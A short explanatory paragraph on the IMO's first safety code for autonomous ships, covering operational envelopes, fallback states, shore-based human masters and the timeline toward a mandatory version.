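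In drafts of the IMO's safety code for autonomous ships, each ship has an operational envelope, much like a car's ODD, and a fallback state for when it can't stay inside that envelope. Every ship also keeps a human master, who may work from the shore. A master on land can't repair a failed engine, so a ship without a crew needs more spare equipment or a tug within reach. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026)).
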